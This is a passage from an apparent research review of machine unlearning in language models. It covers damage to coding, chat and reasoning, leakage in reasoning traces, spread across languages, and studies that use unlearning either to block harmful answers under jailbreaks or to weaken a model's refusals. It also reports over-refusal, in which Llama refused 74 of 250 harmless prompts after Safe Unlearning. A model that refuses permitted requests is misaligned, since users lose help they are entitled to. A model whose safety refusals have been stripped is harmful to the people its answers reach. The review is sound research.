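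For example, an unwanted file might continue `for x in` with `items`. The table uses invented probabilities. PROD keeps the most likely remaining tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.8, the setting that worked best in the experiments.

| Next token | Original model | Without `items` | PROD's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `items` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `data` | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| `range` | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
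| `values` | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| All rarer tokens together | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The model then trains to match the target probabilities $p_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PROD}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{w} p_T(w)\,\log \pi_\theta(w)$$

The sums run over each position t in the file and each token w in the vocabulary. Gradient ascent only makes `items` less likely and doesn't constrain what replaces it. PROD teaches the model to write `data` or `range` instead, both of which are sensible Python. The target stays fixed throughout training, so the model can converge to it, as it can with UNDIAL.

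PROD should still do some harm to syntax. In Python, `else` is almost always followed by a colon. If the original model gives the colon a probability of 0.99, PROD removes it and scales up the probabilities of the other tokens, which share the remaining 1%. The model then learns to write something unusual after `else`, at least in the context of that file. Jiang and colleagues report some loss of coding ability with PROD, mildest in CodeLlama and StarCoder, two of the four models they tried.

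Their benchmark has three tasks:

- For copyrighted code, the model must forget 100 files. Researchers show it the first half of each file and check how closely its continuation matches the second half.
- For insecure code, it must forget 1,916 snippets with known security flaws, in eight programming languages.
- For deprecated code, it must forget functions from old versions of 252 software packages.

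One method "dominates" another if it is at least as good on both forgetting and coding ability and better on at least one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which this happens for CodeLlama-7B. Coding ability is measured with HumanEval in all three tasks.

| Task | GA | DPO | NPO | FLAT | PROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted code | 15.3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| Insecure code | 13.3 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 70.4 |
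| Deprecated functions | 31.5 | 20.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

PROD comes first each time, but only narrowly ahead of NPO on deprecated functions. These percentages are not coding scores, and a method can dominate its rivals simply because they have collapsed. The percentages also don't fit Jiang and colleagues' formula, the share of rival methods that a method dominates, which with four rivals can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers may have compared versions of each model saved at different points in training.

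Broken models also score well on the measure of forgetting. For copyrighted files, the score is one minus the textual similarity between the model's continuation and the real one, so a model that prints only line breaks scores very high. Some of the 90% forgetting score that the older methods achieved probably comes from this kind of breakdown.

As Jiang and colleagues describe them, the older methods also lacked a retain term, which may explain much of the damage. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It tests unlearning of deprecated functions on Qwen2.5-Coder, another coding model, using one score that should fall and another that should rise. For each of four software libraries, gradient ascent lowered both scores, while GD, usually short for gradient ascent with a retain term, lowered the first and raised the second. In one library, the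 second score was 11.1 before unlearning, 1.6 after gradient ascent and 24.7 after GD. These scores measure knowledge of particular libraries, so they don't show how well the model programs in general.

Removing private data from coding models seems to be easier. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested three unlearning methods on three coding models. It reports that direct leaks fell by up to 72% while the models kept over 95% of their functional accuracy. A password or an email address isn't part of a programming language's grammar, so a model can forget it and still write valid code. The edits may also have been gentler, and the two papers measure forgetting differently.

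### Forgetting other kinds of text

The most direct evidence on whether coding survives the removal of another subject comes from *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made Llama-2-7B forget 48 collections of text, one at a time, and then tested it on 31 benchmarks.

Their method alternates between forgetting and repair. It runs gradient ascent on the unwanted collection until perplexity on other text rises above its original level, then trains normally on other text to bring that perplexity back down, and repeats. It stops when the unwanted text is as hard for the model to predict as a scrambled version of it was for the original model.

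This limits spillover but doesn't prevent it. When Zhao and colleagues made the model forget Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity on those articles rose from 5.6 to 28.1. Its perplexity also rose from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics and from 4.7 to 5.1 on law.

The table shows the percentage of coding problems the model solved after forgetting some of the collections. arXiv is a repository of scientific papers, and Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites.

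| Forgotten text | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| Python code | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| C code | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| HTML code | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| All GitHub code | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| All arXiv papers | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| arXiv papers on quantitative biology | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Books | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| Wikipedia | 17.6 | 15.2 |

Forgetting biology papers did little damage to coding. The model solved 20 HumanEval problems instead of 21 and lost 2.6 points on MBPP, which could be chance. Averaged over all eight groups of arXiv papers, which include biology, physics and economics, MBPP fell from 17.0% to 14.3% and HumanEval from 12.8% to 12.5%. Forgetting books or Wikipedia did no clear damage to either score.

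Coding also did better than some other abilities. After the model forgot the biology papers, its score fell from 57.2% to 31.4% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 40.4% to 27.2% on a reading test for middle-school pupils.

The two coding tests sometimes give very different results. After the model forgot HTML, its MBPP score dropped almost to zero, but its HumanEval score rose. After it forgot GitHub, its HumanEval score collapsed and its MBPP score barely changed. Both tests require writing short Python functions, so a real loss of Python ability should lower both scores. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted a Python statement after it forgot HTML, and found minimal change.

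The most likely explanation is that the model could still write Python but no longer gave its answer in a form that one of the tests accepted. The MBPP prompt included one solved example, while the HumanEval prompt had none. A score near zero on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to write Python.

Zhao and colleagues also used examples in several programming languages to make the model forget each of 17 kinds of algorithm, such as sorting. Its score fell to between 6.2% and 10.0% on MBPP, and to 6.1% or less on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that algorithms matter more to coding than any particular language. This can be true only on average, because forgetting Python did more damage than forgetting any algorithm. The algorithm examples also included Python code, so the model lost some Python each time.

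Forgetting code also damages other abilities. After the model forgot GitHub, its score fell from 16.5% to 12.6% on GSM8K and from 3.3% to 1.1% on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. Even its score on Natural Questions, which tests general knowledge, fell from 19.2% to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues take the maths results as evidence that maths and code are closely related.

But forgetting the biology papers lowered GSM8K scores by exactly as much as forgetting GitHub did. Across all 48 experiments, changes in coding scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with changes on GSM8K and 0.37 with those on MATH. The link with MATH, which has harder problems, may be real, but the drop on GSM8K could easily come from general damage to the model.

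There are two reasons to be cautious about the biology results. First, Zhao and colleagues' repair text was a random sample of everything except the unwanted collection, so the model was also being trained on code when it forgot biology papers. RMU's Wikipedia retain set might not protect code nearly as well. Second, Llama-2-7B solved only 21 HumanEval problems to begin with, so it had little coding ability to lose. Its results may not carry over to current models, which can do far more complicated programming.

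### Forgetting cybersecurity or hazardous biology

A limited search found no HumanEval or MBPP scores for models that had unlearned the biology or cybersecurity in WMDP. This is a serious gap, because safety researchers try to remove these subjects most often, and coding is one of the main uses of language models.

Recent papers usually check for damage with MMLU rather than a coding test. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), *EvoMU* (2026), *ICCU* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) all do so in their WMDP experiments. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) adds MT-Bench, a test of conversation. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The model could have lost the ability to write working Python and still got the same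 scores. Some of MMLU's computing questions did reveal damage in earlier tests, but they only ask the model to choose an answer.

Cybersecurity is the more worrying of the two subjects because it overlaps with ordinary computing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 cybersecurity questions from WMDP harmless. One is about which command changes a file's permissions, and another is about how to compress files. Any programmer might need to know this, so a model that answers every WMDP question at random has forgotten too much.

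The same paper works out what score a more selective method should reach. If a model starts at 58%, drops to chance on the dangerous questions and keeps its original accuracy on the harmless ones, it should score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

For a weaker model such as Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, the same calculation gives 28%. A model that had lost the harmless knowledge too would get 25%, only three points less. RMU's version of Zephyr scored 28.2%, so by this estimate it could have kept all its harmless computing knowledge. It could also have got that score by losing some of that knowledge and keeping some of the dangerous kind.

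*SHRED* (2026) argues that RMU causes broader damage. Its method, also called SHRED, lowers WMDP cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, far less than RMU does. The paper estimates that the forget set teaches the answers to only 10–15% of the questions. If so, RMU must lower scores mainly by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole subject. But the estimate rests on a close look at only five questions. A method meant to remove cybersecurity knowledge should also generalise beyond its examples, so not all of this extra forgetting counts as damage.

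Shone and Dunlap's findings suggest that words associated with hacking set off noise inside a model. If so, the model might sort a list correctly but fail to write a login page or a program that sends data over a network. HumanEval consists mostly of small puzzles about lists, numbers and text, so it could miss this kind of damage even if researchers used it. HumanEval would be more likely to detect the broader damage expected from late suppression.

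Jiang and colleagues' insecure-code task comes closest to a direct test because it combines a security-related forget set with HumanEval. But its forget set contains examples of badly written programs, whereas the WMDP forget set is text about attacking computer systems, so a model could respond quite differently to the two.

The evidence is strongest for removing particular code. Researchers have tested this by running the programs a model writes, and crude methods can clearly destroy its ability to write them, though the size of the effect with a good retain set is less certain. There is also good evidence that a developer can block coding with little effect on MMLU, but much weaker evidence that anyone has removed the underlying skill. The evidence on how forgetting another subject affects coding is poor. It comes mainly from one 2024 study of a model that could barely code, and none of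 it covers hazardous biology or cybersecurity.

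## What happens to general chat, reasoning and conduct?

Unlearning could damage a model's conversation while barely changing its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. An MMLU answer is a single letter, but a chat answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the ones after it. If unlearning left a model with a 1% chance of writing nonsense at each token, only 1% of its one-letter answers would be nonsense, but 87% of its 200-token answers would contain some (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

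### Chat scores after RMU

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, they tested conversation with MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues built and described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. In one example, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for it to be rewritten so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A strong language model such as GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average over all turns (*GATEAU*, 2024).

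The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, including the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.33 | 58.1% |
| RMU | 7.10 | 57.1% |
| SSD | 5.48 | 40.7% |
| SCRUB | 1.43 | 51.2% |
| LLMU | 1.00 | 44.7% |

RMU also lowered the score of Yi-34B by 0.06 points and that of Mixtral-8x7B by 0.13. The older methods did far more harm, and MMLU was a poor measure of how much. The model treated with LLMU got the lowest possible chat score but stayed well above chance on MMLU. The model treated with SSD scored lower than the LLMU model on MMLU but much higher on chat.

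RMU's small drop on Zephyr is harder to interpret. With 80 questions and two turns each, there are 160 scores, so a fall of 0.23 in the average is about 37 points in total. Every answer might have become slightly worse, or five answers might have gone from 8 to 1 while the rest stayed the same. A fall of 1.8 points in the average for just one of the eight categories would have the same effect.

The average can also miss damage completely. Only ten of the 80 questions test knowledge of science and technology. If RMU's damage depends on certain vocabulary, as earlier experiments suggest, a model could write gibberish whenever a user mentions a virus and still keep its full score, as long as none of the questions mentions one.

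The judge is another source of error. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But they warn that a judge marking one answer at a time may miss subtle differences, and that scores may shift when the judge changes. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. An unlearned model that writes fluently but reasons badly might therefore score too high.

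MT-Bench conversations also have only two turns. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests model judges on longer exchanges, cites earlier findings that success on single questions does not carry over to long conversations and that even frontier models get much less reliable as a conversation goes on. MT-Bench can't show whether unlearning makes this decline worse.

### Instructions and open-ended answers

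*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology forget set from WMDP and a retain set from Wikipedia. It checks what the models kept with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two tests that require written answers. The written tests are GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a particular format.

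NPO, SimNPO and gradient ascent with a retain term did much more damage on the written tests than on the multiple-choice ones. RMU did better on the written tests, and DPO stayed close to the original model on both. TAR did much worse than RMU.

A multiple-choice test can miss that a model no longer writes coherent text. On one question about RNA viruses, the original model correctly chose B, and the NPO and RMU versions both chose D. When the models could answer freely, the NPO version repeated "@nate" and the RMU version wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

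Fan and colleagues explain the NPO result using the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. NPO had pushed the scores for A, B, C and D down to similarly low values and given meaningless tokens much higher ones. Software that compares only the four letters still picks the highest-scoring one and records an ordinary wrong answer, but a user would see the meaningless tokens.

This example comes from the forgotten subject, where unlearning was meant to produce wrong answers. The written tests are better evidence of spillover, though imperfect. Fan and colleagues combine the two written scores with a harmonic mean, which is never more than twice the lower score. A model with 60% on IFEval and 5% on GSM8K would get about 9%, although it could still follow most instructions. One of the twelve methods, NPO+IRM, also used GSM8K during unlearning, so its score on that test partly reflects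 that exposure.

They also say that NPO's multiple-choice scores are comparable to RMU's, but elsewhere they report MMLU accuracy of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU, so running MMLU would have revealed part of the damage.

*RapidUn* (2025) also ran IFEval on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after removing behaviour learned from poisoned training data. Unlearning could lower accuracy, especially on the strict measure, which counts a prompt as correct only if the model follows every instruction. This measure magnifies small losses. On a prompt with three independent instructions, a drop from 90% to 80% in the model's accuracy on each one lowers its chance of getting the whole prompt right from 73% to 51%.

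Chat ability seems to decline less when the model has to forget only a few invented authors, as in TOFU. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compared eight methods on a small, 1-billion-parameter model, using a win rate on which the original model scores 50%. Seven methods scored between 45% and 60.5%. The eighth, JensUn, scored 25%, even though its MMLU accuracy was 45.4%, slightly above the original's 45.1%. The JensUn model had also lost most of what it should have kept about the other authors.

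Some apparent evidence of preserved ability uses the wrong baseline. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports almost equal IFEval and GSM8K scores for two models that had both already gone through unlearning. The comparison shows that adding an extra loss to SimNPO did little further harm, but not how much harm SimNPO had already done.

### Word problems and trivia

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the clearest numbers on reasoning in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. They applied RMU, representation rerouting and ELM to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short written answers.

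The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. The last column uses a different cybersecurity forget set, named CTFTime after a website about hacking contests.

| Model | Method | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (CTFTime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (original: 50.2) | RMU | 48.6 | 48.2 | 4.5 |
| | Representation rerouting | 48.7 | 3.7 | 21.9 |
| | ELM | 41.6 | 41.1 | 31.5 |
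| Llama-3-8B (original: 75.3) | RMU | 66.4 | 51.8 | 1.8 |
| | Representation rerouting | 71.3 | 73.7 | 6.7 |
| | ELM | 72.3 | 62.9 | 44.2 |

Forgetting biology lowered GSM8K scores by between 1.5 and 9 points. Forgetting cybersecurity was riskier, and in four of the twelve cases the model could then solve almost none of the problems. MMLU scores were a poor indicator of these losses. When RMU was used to make Mistral forget the CTFTime text, the model's GSM8K score fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, while its MMLU score rose from 59.6% to 59.7%.

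These were also relatively good settings. Zhu and colleagues tried many for each combination and averaged the results of the best three, judged equally on forgetting and general ability. GSM8K was one of the three tests of general ability, so good maths scores improved a setting's ranking, but some of the selected models still had no good maths scores.

TriviaQA accuracy fell much less, and in most cases it stayed within about 4 points of the original. The largest drop was again in Mistral with RMU and CTFTime, from 56.8% to 44.0%. (One table gives Mistral's original score as 64.2%, but the reported averages only fit 56.8%.) ELM lowered Llama's accuracy by 6 to 8 points with each forget set.

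Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with another cybersecurity forget set, which they built by having GPT-4o-mini pick relevant passages from large text collections. After Llama forgot this set with RMU, its GSM8K score was as good as before, at 75.6%, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 36.8%. Developers therefore can't substitute one test for the other.

Word problems may have suffered more than trivia because they take several steps to solve, and one mistake can spoil the answer. A model that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time solves 77% of the problems, but at 60% per step it solves only 8%. The form of the forget set could also matter. Accounts of hacking contests often explain step by step how someone solved a puzzle, much as a GSM8K answer does, and Chang and Lee's experiments suggest that damage can spread to text that resembles the forget set in form as well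 as in topic. Both explanations are conjectures, and the second can't fully account for the damage, because representation rerouting with WMDP's own forget set also destroyed Mistral's maths ability but barely affected Llama's.

A score near zero may also exaggerate the loss, as it seems to have done on some coding tests. The scoring program looks for a final number, so a model that reasons correctly but doesn't state its result in the expected way gets no credit. Reading a few dozen failed answers would show whether the reasoning was wrong or only the format.

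Diamant and colleagues found that unlearning biology with RMU reduced Llama's MMLU score to 40%. Two other studies, by Zhu and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, used RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got about 60%. This supports the earlier suspicion that Diamant and colleagues' settings caused most of the drop.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Unlearning can therefore fail in two new ways. The trace may still contain material the model was meant to forget, and the model may lose its ability to reason at length.

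In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They tested the results on AIME 2024 (competition maths), MATH-500 (general maths) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). RMU lowered accuracy considerably on these tests, and NPO reduced it to zero on all three.

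GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. The NPO version's score of zero suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers, which is a more basic failure than bad reasoning. RMU's losses are better evidence about reasoning, though part of its loss on GPQA may come from the forgotten subject, because GPQA includes biology questions.

Wang and colleagues looked for forgotten material in the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a smaller reasoning model. RMU had lowered the accuracy of its final answers on WMDP. Another language model sorted the traces into four groups. Traces in the first group contained only irrelevant reasoning, while those in the other three added relevant facts, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or supported the right answer. Wang and colleagues count these three groups, which made up 19.7% of the traces, as leaks.

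The 19.7% figure needs a baseline, taken from the reasoning traces of a model that never learned the subject, to show how much of it is remaining knowledge. A model that knew nothing and argued for one of four options at random would support the right one a quarter of the time, so some of the supposed leaks could be luck. But the measure also treats irrelevant reasoning as a success, so a model writing gibberish would pass.

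Wang and colleagues tried making the model skip its reasoning trace and discouraging words such as "wait" that often introduce second thoughts. Neither of these simple remedies reliably removed the sensitive material. Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU by also pushing the activations on hazardous reasoning traces towards random directions and by training the model on worked examples of ordinary reasoning. They report that this suppresses the hazardous traces and preserves reasoning ability.

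The worked examples fit the idea that a retain set protects only what resembles it. Wikipedia articles contain few long chains of trial and correction, so training on them does little to preserve that skill. *REDaCT* (2026), a later method for reasoning models, likewise aims to remove the forgotten data's influence from both the reasoning traces and the final answers. The models Wang and colleagues tested are small versions of a system from early 2025, and much stronger reasoning models might respond differently.

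### When the target is a harmful way of answering

Developers sometimes want to change a model's conduct, meaning which requests it refuses and how it answers. They may then want some spread beyond the forget set, because nobody can list every harmful request.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind NPO, tested this in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* with a method they call Safe Unlearning. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and used 100 for training and 100 for testing. Training made harmful answers to the training requests less likely, with a loss similar to NPO's, and also taught the model to refuse them. A retain set of 1,000 ordinary conversations protected general ability.

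The table shows results on those unseen requests, including with ten hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It also shows how often the model refused 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. "Before" is the model after training on the ordinary conversations alone.

| | Mistral-7B: before | Mistral-7B: after | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
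| Harmful answers, asked directly | 67.0% | 1.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, with jailbreaks | 74.2% | 1.7% | 67.8% | 0.8% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 2.8% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 29.6% |
| MT-Bench | 5.53 | 5.55 | 6.74 | 6.78 |

Unlearning clearly generalised beyond its 100 examples. Teaching the models only to refuse worked much less well. With jailbreaks, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the unseen requests, and Llama to 54.3%.

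But Llama also refused 74 of the 250 harmless prompts, up from 10. MT-Bench did not detect this change, and Llama's score on it rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues say that including similar harmless prompts in the training can greatly reduce these refusals.

They attribute the spread to how the model represents answers. When they plotted Llama's activations in two dimensions, harmful answers formed one cluster and harmless ones another, so making some harmful answers less likely may have made nearby ones less likely too. Harmful answers also share steps and stock phrases. In the answer to one unseen request, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The word "Here", which often opens harmful answers, became very unlikely in them, but its probability fell only from 0.934 to 0.928 in an answer about business etiquette in Japan.

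This explanation is plausible but unproven. A plot of clusters shows that harmful answers resemble one another inside the model, but not that this resemblance caused the spread. Reducing a many-dimensional pattern to two dimensions can also distort it. A stronger test would be to predict from the original model's activations which unseen answers will change most, and then check.

The results fit the claim that the model stopped giving harmful answers at least as well as the stronger claim suggested by the paper's title, that a model trained to forget theft also forgets how to make bombs. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works. The Llama model gave useful answers to 97% of them and the Mistral model to 99%, so much of the underlying knowledge remained.

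The spread also had limits. When another model kept rewriting the unseen requests to find a version that worked, 26% still succeeded on Mistral and 15% on Llama. In a broader test of 240 harmful requests in 16 categories, Llama did worse on requests involving subtle bias and on those harmful only in some contexts, and neither kind has a typical harmful answer for the model to unlearn.

### Removing refusals in one domain

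A developer might also want a model to refuse less, for example so that a medical chatbot can discuss medicine. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to weaken the refusals of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in a single domain, then measured refusals in seven. The term "emergent misalignment" comes from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated prompts.

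When the target was cybersecurity, the effect stayed fairly narrow. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 6%. The main side effect was in the "safety" domain, which covers a mix of dangerous requests, where its refusal rate fell from 94% to 64%. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 93% to 10% on cybersecurity but only from 98% to 91% on safety. Its largest side effect was a drop of about 10 points on sensitive content.

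The effect spread much further when the target was safety. The table shows refusal rates in per cent for the original model, the unlearned model, and a model unlearned with a retain set that included refusals from the other domains.

| Domain | Mistral: original | Unlearned | With retain set | Qwen: original | Unlearned | With retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
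| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

Both models ended up refusing cybersecurity requests less often than requests in the target domain. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.1% to 58.0% on Mistral and from 71.7% to 71.5% on Qwen. This is partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of the models whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. Even without that selection, MMLU would be unlikely to detect a change in what a model refuses, because it is an exam on subjects such as law and biology.

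They conclude that the retain set can largely restore refusals in the affected domains, but their results only partly support this. Refusals returned to at least their original rate in two of the twelve combinations of model and domain outside the target domain: cybersecurity and sensitive content, both on Mistral. In the other ten, the retain set recovered about half of the loss or less. On bias, for example, Mistral's refusal rate had fallen by 57 points, and the retain set restored 17 of them.

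"Misalignment" is also a strong word for these results, because Mushtaq and colleagues measured how often a model refuses, whereas Betley and colleagues described models that gave malicious answers to ordinary prompts. A lower refusal rate is sometimes an improvement. After safety unlearning, Qwen refused 10.5% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 51.5%. Llama changed in the opposite direction under Safe Unlearning. As it became more cautious about harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones.

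The domains may also overlap, since "safety" is a broad label and a language model sorted the requests into categories. Some of the spread from safety to cybersecurity could come from similar requests appearing in both sets. Overlap is a less likely explanation for the drop on bias, which was tested with questions about religion.

### Why a behaviour may spread further than a fact

Refusals are worded much the same way whatever the request is about, whereas facts are specific to their subject. If training makes "I can't help with that" less likely after a question about hacking, it also makes it less likely after a question about medicine, unless the model learns to treat the two differently. By the earlier calculus, the gradients for the two refusals should overlap heavily.

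There is some evidence that refusals on different subjects also share mechanisms inside the model. Mushtaq and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusals on many subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for overlap by finding a direction for each domain in an early layer of the original Mistral model. The cybersecurity direction mainly resembled safety requests, while the safety direction resembled requests in every other domain. This pattern matches the domains where refusals fell after unlearning.

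It is only a correlation, based on two target domains. To test the explanation, researchers could choose several new domains, predict the spread from the original model's activations, and measure it.

Chang and Lee's experiment with famous people offers indirect support. Training a model to answer "I don't know" adds a behaviour, and without a retain set it damaged the model's answers to other questions much more than gradient ascent did.

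The difference may shrink or disappear with a retain set. Fan and colleagues found that Llama kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions and solve word problems under DPO, which also teaches refusals, but lost much of it under NPO, which teaches no replacement answer. Mushtaq and colleagues removed Qwen's refusals about cybersecurity with little effect elsewhere, which also shows that the effects of unlearning a behaviour can stay fairly confined. The idea that behaviours generally spread further than facts is therefore a hypothesis. To test it directly, researchers could make one model unlearn a set of facts and a behaviour, using the same method and an equally good retain set, and compare how far each effect spreads.

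## Is the subject also forgotten in other languages, formats and tasks?

A model can lose knowledge it was meant to keep and still remember the forgotten subject in another language. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, made a language model forget two invented authors in English while trying to preserve its knowledge of 198 others. With one method, the probability of correct English answers about the other authors fell to 75% of its earlier level, while the probability of correct Hindi answers about the two forgotten authors fell only to 88%.

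Both the spillover in English and the incomplete forgetting in Hindi fit the earlier account, in which training damages whatever has gradients that overlap with those of the forget set. An English question about another author has nearly the same form as the forget-set questions. The Hindi translation of a forget-set question has the same meaning but almost none of the same words, and nothing in the training connects the two. The gap that Rinberg and colleagues found between target questions and near neighbours may have a similar cause. If a model reacts only to certain wordings, it keeps its harmless neighbouring knowledge, but it may also keep the target knowledge in every other wording.

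### Ten languages

Farashah and colleagues translated TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, from English into nine other languages. They trained Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, on all ten versions, so that it learned every fact in every language. They then made the model unlearn two of the invented authors in one language at a time and tested it in all ten.

They measured the probability per token that the model gave to the correct answer, and divided the value after unlearning by the value before. A ratio of 1 means no forgetting, and a ratio near 0 means the model almost never produces the answer. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, and GradDiff-KL adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The averages in the table come from their results for each language.

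| | GradDiff | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned and tested in English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Unlearned in English, tested in the other nine | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Unlearned in one of the other nine, tested in English | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays within one language. That describes NPO well but understates the effect of GradDiff, which roughly halved the probability in other languages on average. The effect varied widely by language. After GradDiff in English, the ratio of the new probability to the old was 0.25 in French, 0.30 in Indonesian, 0.32 in Korean, 0.50 in Russian and 0.88 in Hindi. Even in French, forgetting was incomplete. The probability per token dropped from 0.96 to 0.24, compared with 0.10 in a model never trained on the two authors.

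They also report that forgetting carries over more easily in some directions than in others. With GradDiff-KL, unlearning in Russian cut the English ratio to 0.20, while unlearning in English cut the Russian ratio only to 0.38. They suggest that English is more stable because the model saw more of it in training. The table supports this only for GradDiff-KL, because the two directions are about equal for the other methods. They also describe the effect of Farsi unlearning on Arabic as strong and the reverse effect as marginal, but the ratios are 0.31 and 0.46, so both effects are large.

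These ratios don't show whether the model would give a user the fact. After NPO in English, the model said in English that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Algiers, but in French it still correctly answered Kuwait. The French question calls him "al-Koweïtien" ("the Kuwaiti"), though, so a model that had never read about him might guess the same. In another example, the model named an invented award in English and correctly named the Prix Goncourt in French. This is better evidence that it kept the fact in French, although the Goncourt is the obvious guess for a French-language literary prize.

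### Why would grammar matter?

Farashah and colleagues correlated the ratios with three measures of distance between languages. The correlation was strongest for syntactic distance, which covers features such as word order, at 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. It was 0.22 to 0.30 for inventory distance, which compares the sets of sounds that languages use, and 0.12 to 0.17 for phonological distance.

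They don't test why syntax comes first, but suggest that structurally similar languages share more of the model's internal representations. A more specific guess, based on the gradient account, is that a training step in one language should affect another more when the two put words in a similar order, because the model then predicts the answer from a similar sequence of ideas. Chang and Lee found a comparable effect within English, where damage spread to questions with a similar form.

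Syntax is still a weak predictor, because a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation. Japanese and Korean are the closest pair by this measure, and forgetting carried over well between them. But Indonesian and Hebrew are equally far from English, and after GradDiff in English the ratio was 0.30 for Indonesian and 0.66 for Hebrew. Korean is further from English than either, yet the model forgot almost as much in Korean as in Indonesian. The correlation with sounds is also odd for a model that only reads text, which suggests that all these distances partly reflect something else, such as shared vocabulary. The 90 pairs come from just ten languages, so they are not independent.

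### Facts learned in one language

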